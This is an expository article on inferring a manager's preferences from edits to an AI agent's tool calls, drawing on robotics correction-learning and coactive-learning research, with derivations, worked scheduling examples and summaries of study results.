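The 22:30 interview needs a lighter response. The calendar event is easy to move, so the agent can leave it in place, point out the unusual hour and hold the invitation email until the manager replies. If the manager confirms the time, the agent should send the email without arguing. If the manager changes it to 10:30, the agent should not treat 22:30 as evidence of what they prefer. But it shouldn't question every edit like this, because people would probably start clicking through its questions too.

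## Inferring preferences from a correction with methods from robotics

An agent that has seen thirty of the manager's edits can estimate what the manager usually wants, but it needs a rule for how much each edit should change the estimate. Robotics researchers have developed such rules for physical corrections, in which a person pushes a robot arm that is doing its task badly. They tested the rules in tasks involving cups, tables and laptops, and only part of the method applies to tool calls.

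### A push as a noisy choice

Suppose a robot arm is holding a mug high enough that it would break if it fell, and a person pushes the arm down as it carries the mug to a table. With the usual control method, the arm yields to the push and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over. An agent does much the same if it runs the manager's edited call and then proposes 09:00 for the next finalist.

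*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the robot should instead treat the push as evidence about what the person wants, and replan the rest of the movement. The same four researchers developed the model further and added a second user study in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021).

The robot's plan is a trajectory, the path the arm takes from start to goal. The model gives each trajectory a utility, which is a weighted sum of its features:

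*U* = *w*₁Φ₁ + *w*₂Φ₂ + … = *w* · Φ

One feature might be the mug's height above the table, and another might be its distance from a laptop. The robot can measure the features Φ, but only the person knows the weights *w*, so the robot has to estimate them.

A push moves the arm at one moment, while utility belongs to a whole trajectory. The robot therefore bends its planned trajectory *r* smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping the start and the goal fixed, and takes the result *h* as the trajectory the person had in mind. It then assumes that the person made a noisy choice:

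P(*h*) ∝ exp(*w* · Φ(*h*) − *λ*‖*h* − *r*‖²)

As in Milli and colleagues' model of error-prone orders, better choices are more likely but not certain. The last term is an addition that represents effort. People prefer not to push further than they need to, and *λ* sets the strength of that preference.

### Deriving the update

To turn this expression into a probability, the robot would have to compare *h* with every trajectory the person might have chosen, which takes too long while the arm is moving. Losey and colleagues approximate the comparison by expanding the expression around the robot's own trajectory. This leaves:

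P(*h*) ≈ exp(*w* · [Φ(*h*) − Φ(*r*)] − *λ*‖*h* − *r*‖²)

The robot also has an earlier estimate of the weights, *ŵ*, and considers weights less likely the further they are from it, in proportion to exp(−‖*w* − *ŵ*‖²/2*α*). Multiplying the two expressions and taking the logarithm gives the quantity to maximize. The effort term drops out because it doesn't contain *w*:

*w* · [Φ(*h*) − Φ(*r*)] − ‖*w* − *ŵ*‖²/2*α*

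The first part favors weights that make the corrected trajectory look much better than the original. The second part holds the weights close to the earlier estimate. At the maximum the derivative is zero:

Φ(*h*) − Φ(*r*) − (*w* − *ŵ*)/*α* = 0

Solving for *w* gives the update:

new *w* = *ŵ* + *α*[Φ(*h*) − Φ(*r*)]

So the robot subtracts the original features from the corrected ones and moves its weights in the direction of the difference. The step size *α* sets how far they move. The preference perceptron, an algorithm from research on coactive learning, has a similar update.

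The plus sign is correct only if higher utility is better and the original is subtracted from the correction. If the weights describe costs, the sign becomes a minus. Bajcsy and colleagues derived the update for rewards but scored the movements in their experiment as costs, so a developer who uses the paper's update has to check which applies. An agent with the wrong sign would propose more early meetings each time the manager moved one later.

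### Ten people and a robot arm

In the first user study, ten people pushed a robot arm to correct it when it tilted a cup, held it too high or carried it over a laptop. In one condition the robot learned from the pushes, and in the other it only yielded to them. When the robot learned, participants spent significantly less time correcting it and used significantly less force, and the arm's movement was closer to the correct one.

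Participants also rated both robots on seven-point scales. The learning robot scored 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and 4.8 for working with them on the task, while the other robot scored 1.7 and 1.8. Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable.

The researchers chose the right movement for each task and showed it to the participants beforehand. The study therefore shows that a robot can recover a known preference from pushes, but not how often people's corrections express a preference. An edit to a tool call can have several other causes.

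### An interview moved and shortened

Suppose the manager moves the interview from 09:00 to 10:30 and shortens it from 60 minutes to 45. The agent has three features: whether the meeting starts before 10:00 (1 for yes, 0 for no), its length in hours, and whether it has a video link (1 or 0). The step size is 0.5.

| | Starts before 10:00 | Hours | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's call | 1 | 1 | 1 |
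| Manager's version | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Difference | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Change in weights | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0 |

The weight on video stays the same because both versions have a video link. This seems right, since the manager may never have looked at the link.

If all the weights were zero before the edit, the agent's original call now has a utility of −0.625 and the manager's version about −0.09. Ignoring effort, and with only these two options, the noisy-choice model gives the manager a 63% chance of preferring the edited version, up from 50%. This modest change in the estimate can greatly change the agent's behavior, because an agent that always proposes the call with the highest utility will avoid every start before 10:00 unless another feature outweighs the −0.5.

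With the weight on hours, shorter meetings now always have higher utility, so if nothing else favors a longer one, the best interview has zero length. The robot arms had a fixed goal and a built-in preference for short paths, which helped keep their movements sensible. A calendar agent would need something similar, such as a minimum meeting length or a feature that measures how far a meeting is from its usual length.

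### Updating one feature at a time

A robot arm with seven joints is hard to push accurately. Somebody who wants a cup closer to the table may also tilt it by accident, and the robot then learns to carry tilted cups. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. To reduce it, they tested a rule that assumes the person meant to change only one feature with each correction. The robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. For the manager's edit, the change in weights becomes (−0.5, 0, 0).

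This is the better result if the manager shortened the interview only because another meeting starts at 11:15. In that case the manager has nothing against hour-long interviews, and updating every weight would wrongly push the agent toward shorter ones.

But if the manager also thinks an hour is too long, the one-feature rule discards a real preference. The agent will propose sixty minutes for the next finalist, and the manager will have to shorten that interview too. The agent will learn from this second edit because it changes only the length. A robot may get its second correction within seconds, but the agent may have to wait a week, and by then the manager may approve the longer interview rather than edit it.

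The choice of units also matters. If length is measured in minutes, the difference becomes (−1, −15, 0), and an agent using the one-feature rule would learn about the length and ignore the early start. Losey and colleagues normalize their features to make them comparable, and an agent would have to do the same.

A second study with twelve people compared the two rules. In one task the arm held the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

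| What the researchers measured | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights overall | No significant difference | One feature at a time was better |
| Final angle of the cup | One feature at a time was better | One feature at a time was better |
| Final height | Updating every feature was better | One feature at a time was better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one feature at a time | Fewer with one feature at a time |

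When only the height was wrong, the robot learned the height less accurately with the one-feature rule, probably because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it and the robot then ignored the change in height. Participants reported having to undo fewer mistakes with the one-feature rule, but the time and force they used did not differ significantly. They knew which rule the robot was using, which may have affected their pushes and their ratings.

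In a simulation with a clumsy person, the robot needed correction at an average of 5.24 moments when it updated every feature and 3.56 when it updated only one. With a perfectly accurate person, the two rules produced the same behavior. People who type a new value are usually closer to the accurate person, because they rarely change a value by accident. The one-feature rule is therefore probably less useful for tool calls than for robot arms. It still helps when one deliberate change is only a side effect of another, as with the 11:15 meeting.

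### What the person could have chosen

The noisy-choice model depends on which options the person had. Jeon and colleagues describe two ways to interpret a correction. The robot can compare only the original and corrected trajectories, or it can assume that the person chose from all the corrections they could have made. The larger set makes the choice more informative, because the person also passed over many other options. But the robot has to guess what was in the set, and a wrong guess may lead it to a wrong conclusion.

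Suppose the agent is deciding whether the manager wants no meetings before 10:00 or none before 10:30. It considers both equally likely, and it assumes that an unacceptable time has a utility 2 lower than an acceptable one. If the manager could choose only between 09:00 and 10:30, the edit doesn't help the agent decide, because 10:30 is better than 09:00 by the same amount under both preferences.

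Now suppose the manager could have chosen any half hour from 09:00 to 11:00. A manager who accepts 10:00 has three good options and would choose 10:30 about 31% of the time. A manager who wants nothing before 10:30 has two good options and would choose 10:30 about 42% of the time. After the edit, the agent should think it about 58% likely that the manager wants nothing before 10:30.

But if 10:00 was already taken, the manager had the same two good options under either preference, so the edit again doesn't distinguish between the preferences. An agent that didn't check the calendar would wrongly conclude that the manager had turned down 10:00.

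A choice also gives no evidence about what all the options share. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot crosses a grid and every possible correction ends at the same goal, so the corrections don't show whether the person wants it to go there. Similarly, if the manager was only choosing a time on Tuesday, the choice of 10:30 doesn't show that Tuesday was a good day.

### Corrections that no known feature explains

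The robot can learn preferences only about features it has. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a person's correction is about a feature the robot lacks. In one example, a person pushes the arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot has a feature only for its distance from the table. The pushes happen to change that distance too, so with the ordinary update the robot learns a false preference about it, and the arm starts to oscillate.

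Their solution is to estimate the probability *p* that the robot's features explain the correction, and to learn less when *p* is low. They work with costs, so their version has a minus sign. In terms of utility it becomes:

new *w* = *ŵ* + *αp*[Φ(*h*) − Φ(*r*)]

If *p* is 0.2, the manager's edit changes the weights by only (−0.1, −0.025, 0). If *p* is zero, the robot learns nothing from the correction.

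To estimate *p*, the robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push. A person who wants the cup lower will push roughly straight down. If they push mostly sideways and the cup drops a little, they probably wanted something else. Bobu and colleagues told twelve people what to correct and used their pushes to calibrate this estimate.

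They then ran a user study, also with twelve participants. The new update brought the robot significantly closer to the right movement than the ordinary one did when the robot lacked the relevant feature, but the two did not differ significantly when it had the feature. The test for missing features that Milli and colleagues proposed needs several orders, whereas this estimate works on a single correction.

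A known feature can also fit a correction by coincidence. In a related test, people guided the arm through a complete movement while keeping the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of their paths also stayed well away from a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were avoiding the laptop. Adding more features makes such coincidences more likely, and the only remedy Bobu and colleagues see is more data from more varied situations.

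This problem is probably extreme for a language model. It can suggest a plausible reason for almost any edit, so a reason that fits the edit is only weak evidence that the person had that reason.

The test based on effort doesn't work for typed edits either, since 10:30 takes as many keystrokes as 10:00. An agent could instead look for a part of the change that its explanation doesn't cover. If the manager only wanted to avoid starting before 10:00, a 10:00 start would have been enough, so the extra half hour may have a separate reason. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask when none of its explanations fits. Asking is easier for an agent that already communicates in text.

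### When several features explain the same change

A correction often has several possible explanations. Moving the interview from 09:00 to 10:30 changes three features from true to false: "starts before 10:00", "is an early interview with a finalist" and "is an early meeting with this attendee". If the agent updates every feature, all three weights fall by 0.5, as though the manager had all three preferences. The one-feature rule doesn't identify the right one, because all three features changed by the same amount.

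Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) explain in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that robots have the same difficulty. When a person drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the edge of the table, takes a longer path and changes its posture. The person could have wanted any of these changes.

Their method, FERRET, also lets the person change the scene instead of the movement. The robot repeats the same movement while the person moves objects until the movement is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, only the laptop's position can explain why the movement became acceptable.

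In one test a cup stood next to the laptop, and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. None of the models learned this from corrections to the arm's movement. When the laptop moved instead, one of the three FERRET models learned roughly the right area to avoid, while the other two marked too large an area.

Another test required the robot to avoid the laptop only when it was carrying an open cup. The researchers moved the arm rather than the objects, and added examples with a closed cup, whose position didn't matter. The two models that had marked too large an area were the best at ignoring the laptop when the cup was closed. For an agent, a carefully reviewed 09:00 budget meeting could similarly show where the manager does not mind an early start.

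Ngui and colleagues produced all the examples themselves and have not yet run a user study. It isn't clear how well the method works with examples from other people, or when people would rather move the laptop than the arm.

An agent could apply the same idea by keeping its proposal fixed and asking about different circumstances. For example, it could ask the manager whether 09:00 would suit a finalist who lives nearby. If the manager says yes, the edit is more likely to have been about the attendee's journey and less likely to reflect a general dislike of early meetings.

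### Corrections that make sense only together

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) studied two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag toward the wrong side of a table. A person could push only one arm at a time. The first push sent that arm in the right direction but squeezed or stretched the bag, and a push on the other arm restored the bag's shape. A robot that learns from each push separately will infer from the first one that the person doesn't care about the bag.

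Their robot evaluates the whole sequence of pushes so far. For each candidate set of weights, it adds up the utility of the trajectory after each push, counting recent trajectories more heavily, and subtracts the person's effort. It then compares this total with the best total that the same number of pushes could have achieved under those weights. If the person could have done much better, those weights probably don't describe what they want.

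Nine people corrected the arms, and the robot had to identify their assigned preference from three candidates. It was right 82% of the time when it used the whole sequence of corrections, 53% when it compared only the first and last trajectories, and 31% when it treated each push separately. Random guessing would have been right about 33% of the time. In a simpler simulated task with one robot, comparing the first and last trajectories worked about as well as using the whole sequence.

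The manager's edits can also depend on each other. Suppose the agent proposes one finalist for 09:00 and another for 10:30, and the manager swaps them one at a time. The first edit suggests that the manager dislikes early meetings, and the second suggests the opposite. The two changes to the weight on early starts cancel out, but if the agent acts between the edits, it may needlessly offer a third finalist a later time. Even after both edits, the agent doesn't learn that the manager cared about the order of the finalists unless it has a feature for order.

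The agent can avoid the first problem by waiting until the manager has reviewed both calls. Comparing the original and final versions is probably enough for most tool calls, because a person can usually set each value to exactly what they want. The people with the grocery bag couldn't do that, so some of what they wanted showed only in the sequence of their corrections.

### Teaching the agent or only fixing the call

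The methods so far assume that the person wants a better result and isn't trying to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examine what happens if this is wrong. In their example, a person shows a robot a route that can cross grass or follow a pavement. If walking on the grass is allowed, someone who only wants to reach the goal may go either way, but someone teaching the robot will cross the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that expects a teacher will therefore treat a walk on the pavement as strong evidence that the grass is forbidden. This conclusion is too strong if the person was only walking to the goal.

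An agent that assumed the manager was trying to teach it would infer too much from the 10:30 start. It would conclude that 10:30 was the earliest start the manager would accept, because a teacher who accepted 10:00 would have typed 10:00 to show the exact limit. It would also conclude that the manager approved of the video link, because a teacher would otherwise have changed it. A manager who was quickly fixing the call may not have thought about the limit or the link.

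Milli and Dragan prove that it is worse to mistake an ordinary person for a teacher than to mistake a teacher for an ordinary person. The person and the robot share a payoff, which could be the accuracy of the robot's conclusions. The proof has three steps:

1. When the person teaches, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as one that doesn't, because it responds to a teacher in the best possible way.
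2. When the robot doesn't expect teaching, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't, because the model defines teaching as an improvement for such a robot.
3. When the person doesn't teach, a robot that doesn't expect teaching does at least as well as one that does, again because it responds in the best possible way.

Together these steps rank three cases, from highest to lowest: a teacher whom the robot takes literally, an ordinary person whom the robot takes literally, and an ordinary person whom the robot mistakes for a teacher.

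Milli and Dragan also used data from an earlier experiment in which sixty people chose routes across colored tiles, some of which deducted points. The experimenters told some participants that another person would learn from their route. Even for these participants, a robot that interpreted the routes literally was slightly more accurate than one that assumed they were teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. This may be partly because only 70% of these participants behaved more like the model's teacher than like someone just heading for the goal.

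These were complete demonstrations rather than corrections, but there is even less reason to expect teaching when someone edits an action at an approval step, since they usually want to get on with the task. It is safer to assume that the manager was fixing the call. A manager who adds the comment "never before 10:00" is clearly teaching.

Milli and Dragan also prove that a model can be better at predicting what people do but worse at inferring what they want. If a developer trains an agent to predict the manager's next edit, predicting those edits well doesn't show that the agent has understood why the manager made the last one.

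### From movements to parameters

A push has a direction, and the robot can often continue in it. If the person wants the cup lower, slightly lower than where they pushed it may be better still. Start times have an order too, but many other parameters don't. If the manager changes an email's recipient from Ana to Ben, there is no next person in the same direction. The agent can learn from the change only through features such as "works in the legal department", and any two people differ in many such features.

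The size of a push also carries some information, because people don't push harder than they need to, but the size of a typed edit is a poor guide to its importance. Changing `/projects` to `/projects/drafts` takes seven keystrokes and may prevent the loss of a year's work.

Some edits don't fit a weighted sum. If the manager corrects an old email address, the agent should replace the address, not lower the weight of a feature. The problem is more serious for limits on the agent's authority, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any penalty in a weighted sum. An agent that stores "delete only drafts" as a weight of −0.5 may decide that a full disk justifies deleting something else. It should store such a limit as a rule that no benefit can override.

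The robot also responds much sooner. It replans during the push, and as Bobu and colleagues describe, the person can stop pushing once they feel the arm change course. If the robot learns the wrong thing, the person can push again immediately. These robots mostly applied what they learned to the current task, but the manager sees no effect of the agent's inference until the next similar call, which may belong to a different task.

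Discrete parameters make the calculation easier. A robot can't compare a correction with every possible trajectory, but a working day has only about twenty half-hour start times, so an agent can calculate the noisy-choice probabilities exactly. It can also keep a probability for each explanation of the edit instead of a single estimate of the weights. Losey and colleagues compared these two approaches in a simple simulation with two possible preferences, measuring regret, the utility the robot loses compared with the best movement. Normalized regret was 0.55 with probabilities and 0.62 with a single estimate. The gain was small, but it might be larger for the manager's edit, where the possible explanations lead to different proposals for the next meeting.

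## Coactive learning, where an edit is better but not best

The manager who moved the interview from 09:00 to 10:30 might have preferred 11:30. People often stop looking once they find something good enough. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) studies how a system can learn from people who improve its suggestions without perfecting them.

In each round of coactive learning, the system receives a context, such as a search query, and proposes an object, such as a ranked list of web pages. The person responds with a better object, and the system updates its estimate of what the person wants. If a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D and the user clicks on B and D, the engine can infer that the user would have preferred the order B, D, A, C, though there may be an even better order. For an agent, the context is the task and the calendar, the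 object is a tool call, and the better object is the manager's edited call.

Supervised learning, a more common approach, would treat the edited call as the correct answer, so the agent would conclude that 10:30 is better than every other time, including 11:30. In coactive learning, the agent concludes only that 10:30 is better than 09:00. The manager also never has to give numerical ratings, which people find hard to do consistently.

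### How much better an edit has to be

An agent can't learn much if every edit is only a hair better than its proposal. Shivaswamy and Joachims therefore measure how much of the possible improvement the person makes. Let *p* be the agent's proposal, *e* the edited version and *b* the best available action. An edit is *α*-informative if

*U*(*e*) − *U*(*p*) ≥ *α*[*U*(*b*) − *U*(*p*)] − *ξ*

The left side is the improvement the person made. The bracket on the right is the largest improvement they could have made, and *α* is a fraction greater than 0 and at most 1. The slack *ξ* allows for error.

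Suppose a 09:00 start has a utility of 2 for the manager, 10:30 has 5, and 11:30, the best start, has 8. The edit from 09:00 to 10:30 gains 3 of a possible 6, so it is *α*-informative with *α* = 0.5 and no slack. If the manager had picked a time with a utility of 4, the edit would have gained 2 instead of the required 3, and the slack *ξ* would be 1.

*Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015), a longer version of the work, also allows the slack to be negative. If the manager had chosen 11:30, the gain would have been 3 more than required, so *ξ* would have been −3, which could offset a poor edit in another round.

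The agent doesn't know *α*, which appears only in the analysis and not in the learning algorithm. In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) extend the same idea to other kinds of feedback, including choices between two actions. They also point out that nobody can calculate *α* in practice.

### The preference perceptron

The basic algorithm, the preference perceptron, uses a weighted sum of features, as the robots that learned from pushes did. It starts with every weight at zero, always proposes the action with the highest estimated utility, and updates its weights after each response:

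next *w* = *w* + Φ(*e*) − Φ(*p*)

This is the update for physical corrections with a step size of 1.

Suppose that over several rounds the agent alternates between scheduling finalist interviews and budget meetings, and only 09:00 and 10:30 are free. The agent uses two features, "starts before 10:00" and "is an interview that starts before 10:00". The manager mildly likes early starts (a weight of 1) but strongly dislikes early interviews (a weight of −3). An early interview therefore has a utility of −2, an early budget meeting has 1, and anything at 10:30 has 0. Assume the agent always picks the wrong time when its estimates are tied.

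| Meeting | Agent proposes | Manager's response | Weights afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Interview | 09:00 | Changes to 10:30 | (−1, −1) |
| 2. Budget | 10:30 | Changes to 09:00 | (0, −1) |
| 3. Interview | 10:30 | Approves | (0, −1) |
| 4. Budget | 10:30 | Changes to 09:00 | (1, −1) |
| 5. Interview | 09:00 | Changes to 10:30 | (0, −2) |
| 6. Budget | 10:30 | Changes to 09:00 | (1, −2) |
| 7. Interview | 10:30 | Approves | (1, −2) |
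| 8. Budget | 09:00 | Approves | (1, −2) |

After the first edit, the agent wrongly avoids early starts for every kind of meeting. The second edit partly reverses this, because it changes the weight on "starts before 10:00" but not the weight on the interview feature. By the end, the agent gets both kinds of meeting right and needs no more edits. Its weights of 1 and −2 differ from the manager's 1 and −3 but lead to the same proposals.

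### Deriving the regret bound

Shivaswamy and Joachims judge the algorithm by its regret, the utility the person loses because the agent proposed *p* rather than the best action *b*. They prove an upper limit on the average regret over *T* rounds. The proof needs a few more symbols:

- *v* is the list of the person's true weights, and ‖*v*‖ is its length as a vector.
- *w* is the agent's list of weights.
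- *R* is the greatest length that any action's list of features can have.
- A subscript *t* marks the round, and Σ means the sum over all *T* rounds.

**Step 1: the agent's weights grow slowly.** Squaring the length of the updated weights gives

‖next *w*‖² = ‖*w*‖² + 2*w* · [Φ(*e*) − Φ(*p*)] + ‖Φ(*e*) − Φ(*p*)‖²

The middle term can't be positive, because the agent proposed *p* and so must have scored it at least as high as *e*. The last term is at most (2*R*)², or 4*R*². After *T* rounds the squared length is therefore at most 4*R*²*T*, and the length is at most 2*R*√*T*.

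**Step 2: the weights record the person's improvements.** Each update adds Φ(*e*) − Φ(*p*) to the weights. Multiplying that difference by *v* gives the utility the person gained by editing. Over all the rounds,

*v* · *w* = Σ[*U*(*eₜ*) − *U*(*pₜ*)]

This holds in the table. The manager's five edits gained 2, 1, 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 7, and the final weights also give 1 × 1 + (−3) × (−2) = 7.

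**Step 3: the total improvement has a limit.** By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Together with the first two steps, this gives

Σ[*U*(*eₜ*) − *U*(*pₜ*)] ≤ 2*R*√*T* ‖*v*‖

**Step 4: from improvements to regret.** If the edits are *α*-informative, the total improvement is at least *α* times the total regret, minus the total slack. Substituting this into step 3 and dividing by *αT* gives

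average regret ≤ 2*R*‖*v*‖ / (*α*√*T*) + Σ*ξₜ* / (*αT*)

The first term shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve it. The second term is the average slack divided by *α*. If people keep making errors at the same rate, the second term doesn't shrink, and the bound can't fall below it. The contexts can differ in every round, so the manager doesn't have to schedule the same meeting twice.

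### An average over many rounds

For the meetings in the table, *R* is √2 and ‖*v*‖ is √10, and *α* is 1 because, with only two free slots, the manager's edit is always the best choice. The bound on average regret is then about 8.94/√*T*. After one meeting the bound is 8.94, although the regret from a single meeting can't exceed 2. An agent that chose the wrong time for every meeting would have an average regret of about 1.5, and the bound doesn't fall below that until about the thirty-sixth meeting.

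The bound therefore doesn't determine what the agent should conclude from the first edit. In the table, the agent drew a wrong conclusion from that edit and still stayed well within the bound. Its average regret over eight meetings was 0.875, and the limit was 3.16. A low average can also include an occasional serious mistake, so the bound doesn't justify letting an agent delete files without asking.

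Learning can be much faster than the bound guarantees. When Shivaswamy and Joachims used a large set of real film ratings to simulate recommendations, regret fell substantially within tens of recommendations, even when the simulated users made only moderate improvements.

No algorithm can improve on the one-over-square-root rate in every case. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove this with an example in which each round involves a new feature, so earlier edits don't help. Better rates are possible when the number of features is limited. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, 2026) gives a method for which, if the user always chooses the best action, total regret grows only in proportion to *d* log *T*, where *d* is the number of features. Average regret then falls almost as fast as 1/*T*.

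If the user's choices aren't the best, the limit on regret in Sakaue's result rises with the square root of their total shortfall. Regret there is also a weaker measure, because it compares the system's recommendations with the user's choices, not with the best action. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) explains that this weaker comparison is needed because no method can guarantee performance close to the best if the user's choices might have nothing to do with their preferences. Coactive learning can compare recommendations with the best action only because *α* ties each edit to that action.

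### Edits that are small, mistaken or missing

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether people's responses improve on what the system proposed, using records of sixteen students who answered ten questions with Google. For each query, they moved the results a student had clicked to the top of the list, and five people judged the relevance of the pages. The new order was better for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%. Most of the rest were unchanged because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. The pattern held even for students who, without knowing it, received Google's top ten results in reverse order.

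An edit to a tool call is more deliberate than a click, so it probably improves on the proposal more often, but the improvement may be small. If the manager moves the interview to 09:30, which has a utility of 3, the edit closes one sixth of the gap instead of half. If all the manager's edits are like this, the first term of the bound is three times as large. The effect in practice may be smaller. In a simulated ranking task, Shivaswamy and Joachims compared users who always closed the whole gap with users who had to close at least a tenth of it. Regret was higher with the second group, but by much less than a factor of ten, because these users often closed more than a tenth of the gap.

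Suppose the manager instead types 22:30 by mistake, which has a utility of 0. The edit lowers utility by 2 when it should have raised it by at least 3, so *ξ* is 5, and with *α* at 0.5 the slip adds 10/*T* to the bound. Over a hundred meetings that is only 0.1, but similar slips in one meeting out of ten would add 1.0 however long the agent keeps learning.

The preference perceptron treats a slip like any other edit. If it has a feature for evening meetings, it may offer the next finalist 22:30, and the manager will have to correct this with another edit, but the perceptron can recover. Some other methods use each choice to rule out every set of weights that conflicts with it. As *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) points out, a suboptimal choice can make such a method rule out the person's true weights.

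Careless approvals also count as errors. If the manager clicks "approve" on the 09:00 interview without reading it, the improvement is zero when it should have been at least 3, so *ξ* is 3. The agent's weights don't change, so it will make the same proposal next time. A manager who tolerates small flaws has a similar effect. Schmittle and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot car with programmed teachers that corrected it only when its choice was bad enough. In two of three environments, the car never fully learned to follow the teacher's preferences, which the researchers attribute to the teachers tolerating too much.

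### Preferences that change and information the agent lacks

The proof compares every round with the same true weights *v*. Suppose that in June the manager stops minding early interviews. Whether *v* describes the old preference or the new one, edits made under the other preference add slack. Newer theory still assumes fixed preferences. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026), for example, assumes both a fixed utility and a user who always chooses the best action.

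One-time reasons, such as a fire drill, cause similar trouble if the agent has no feature for them.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) found in *Actionable Feedback* that edits often depend on information the system lacks. They examined 30,000 medical encounters in which clinicians edited notes drafted by an AI product. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's input didn't support, such as something the clinician had observed but nobody had recorded. Such a note may well be better than the draft, but the model couldn't have written it from its input. When they trained models on partly synthetic edits of this sort as correct answers, the models produced more unsupported content. Coactive learning doesn't solve this problem, because comparing the edit with the draft can also teach a model that unsupported details are good.

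### Asking why the edit is better

An agent that lacks a feature can ask for it. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) extends the preference perceptron so that the agent sometimes asks the person why the edited version is better. The agent turns the answer into a new feature with a weight of zero, then updates all the weights as usual.

The agent asks about an edit only when no set of weights could explain all the edits so far. Suppose the scheduling agent had only the feature "starts before 10:00". The manager's first edit requires a negative weight on this feature, and the second requires a positive one. Since no weight can be both, the agent asks why the budget meeting should be at 09:00. The manager might reply that early starts are fine except for interviews, which gives the agent the feature it was missing. The agent wouldn't have asked after the first edit, because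 a negative weight explained that edit.

The regret bound gains a term for the part of each improvement that comes from features the agent doesn't yet have. Good answers shrink this term, but each takes some of the person's time.

Teso and colleagues tested coactive critiquing with simulated users who made the smallest change that improved the proposal. In an artificial task with fifty features, ordinary coactive learning given all fifty found the best option for the typical user after 11 rounds. Coactive critiquing started with two features and took 41 rounds, and had acquired about thirty features by then. Ordinary coactive learning given 80% of the features never found the best option for the typical user. In a harder trip-planning task, critiquing eventually did about as well as a version that had 60% of the features from the start, while using far fewer features.

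The simulated users could always name a relevant feature, though not always the most important one. Real people may struggle to explain their choices. A single mistake can also conflict with every earlier edit, and the agent may then keep asking questions that have no useful answer. Teso and colleagues recognized this risk but didn't encounter it in their tests.

### Robots in kitchens and at checkouts

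Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, applied the preference perceptron to robot arms and called the result the trajectory preference perceptron. The robot generates possible movements and ranks them by estimated utility. The person can pick a better movement from the list, or correct one point on the path by moving the arm or an on-screen model of it. The robot estimates utility from features of the movement and the objects involved, so it can learn to keep a knife away from people or water away from a laptop.

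They tested the method on 35 household tasks and 16 grocery checkout tasks. Experts rated thousands of movements from 1 to 5, and the researchers divided the rating of the robot's top-ranked movement by the best rating available. A perfect score is 1. These are average scores over twenty rounds of feedback, for robots that began with no training:

| Method | Grocery checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
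| Avoids collisions but ignores preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Follows preferences that a programmer wrote | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Treats each correction as the best movement | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Trajectory preference perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The third method treats an edit as the correct answer. Jain and colleagues attribute its low scores to the contradictory examples it collected, since a movement a user chose in one round could be worse than one they chose later. The two methods also calculate their weights differently, so their different assumptions about edits may not explain the whole gap.

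Seven people then trained real robots on ten tasks each until they were satisfied. They needed about five pieces of feedback per task. At the grocery checkout, where the researchers recorded the time, a task took 5.5 minutes on average. An agent that gets one edit per meeting would need about five meetings to get as much feedback as a robot got on one task.

### Coactive learning for language models

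The preference perceptron needs a list of features and a way to find the action with the highest estimated utility. A language model has neither, and it can't compare every text it might write. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) adapts the approach with an algorithm called CoRLL. The model drafts a text, a user edits it, and CoRLL trains the model to make the edited version more likely relative to the draft. To approximate the best proposal, the model can write several drafts and submit the one it rates highest.

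Tucker and colleagues also generalized the regret bound to any method that learns from pairs of options. The general bound keeps the slack term but swaps the term that shrinks with √*T* for a measure of how well the method learns to rank the pairs. Nobody can calculate this measure in advance for a large language model, so the guarantee is much less specific than for a weighted sum.

In the experiments, a second language model played the user. It either supplied a text only slightly better than the draft or rewrote the draft's last few tokens (word fragments). The trained model improved at summarizing posts even when the simulated user rewrote only the last five tokens. It also kept improving even as the share of edits that made the text worse eventually passed 35% for summaries and 45% for a general assistant.

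They compared this with the usual method, in which the model writes both texts and a person picks the better one. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the coactively trained model's summaries to the original model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% for the model trained the usual way. On the assistant task the figures were 59% and 54%. A likely reason is that the simulated user could add something the model would rarely have written itself, while someone choosing between two drafts is limited to what the model wrote.

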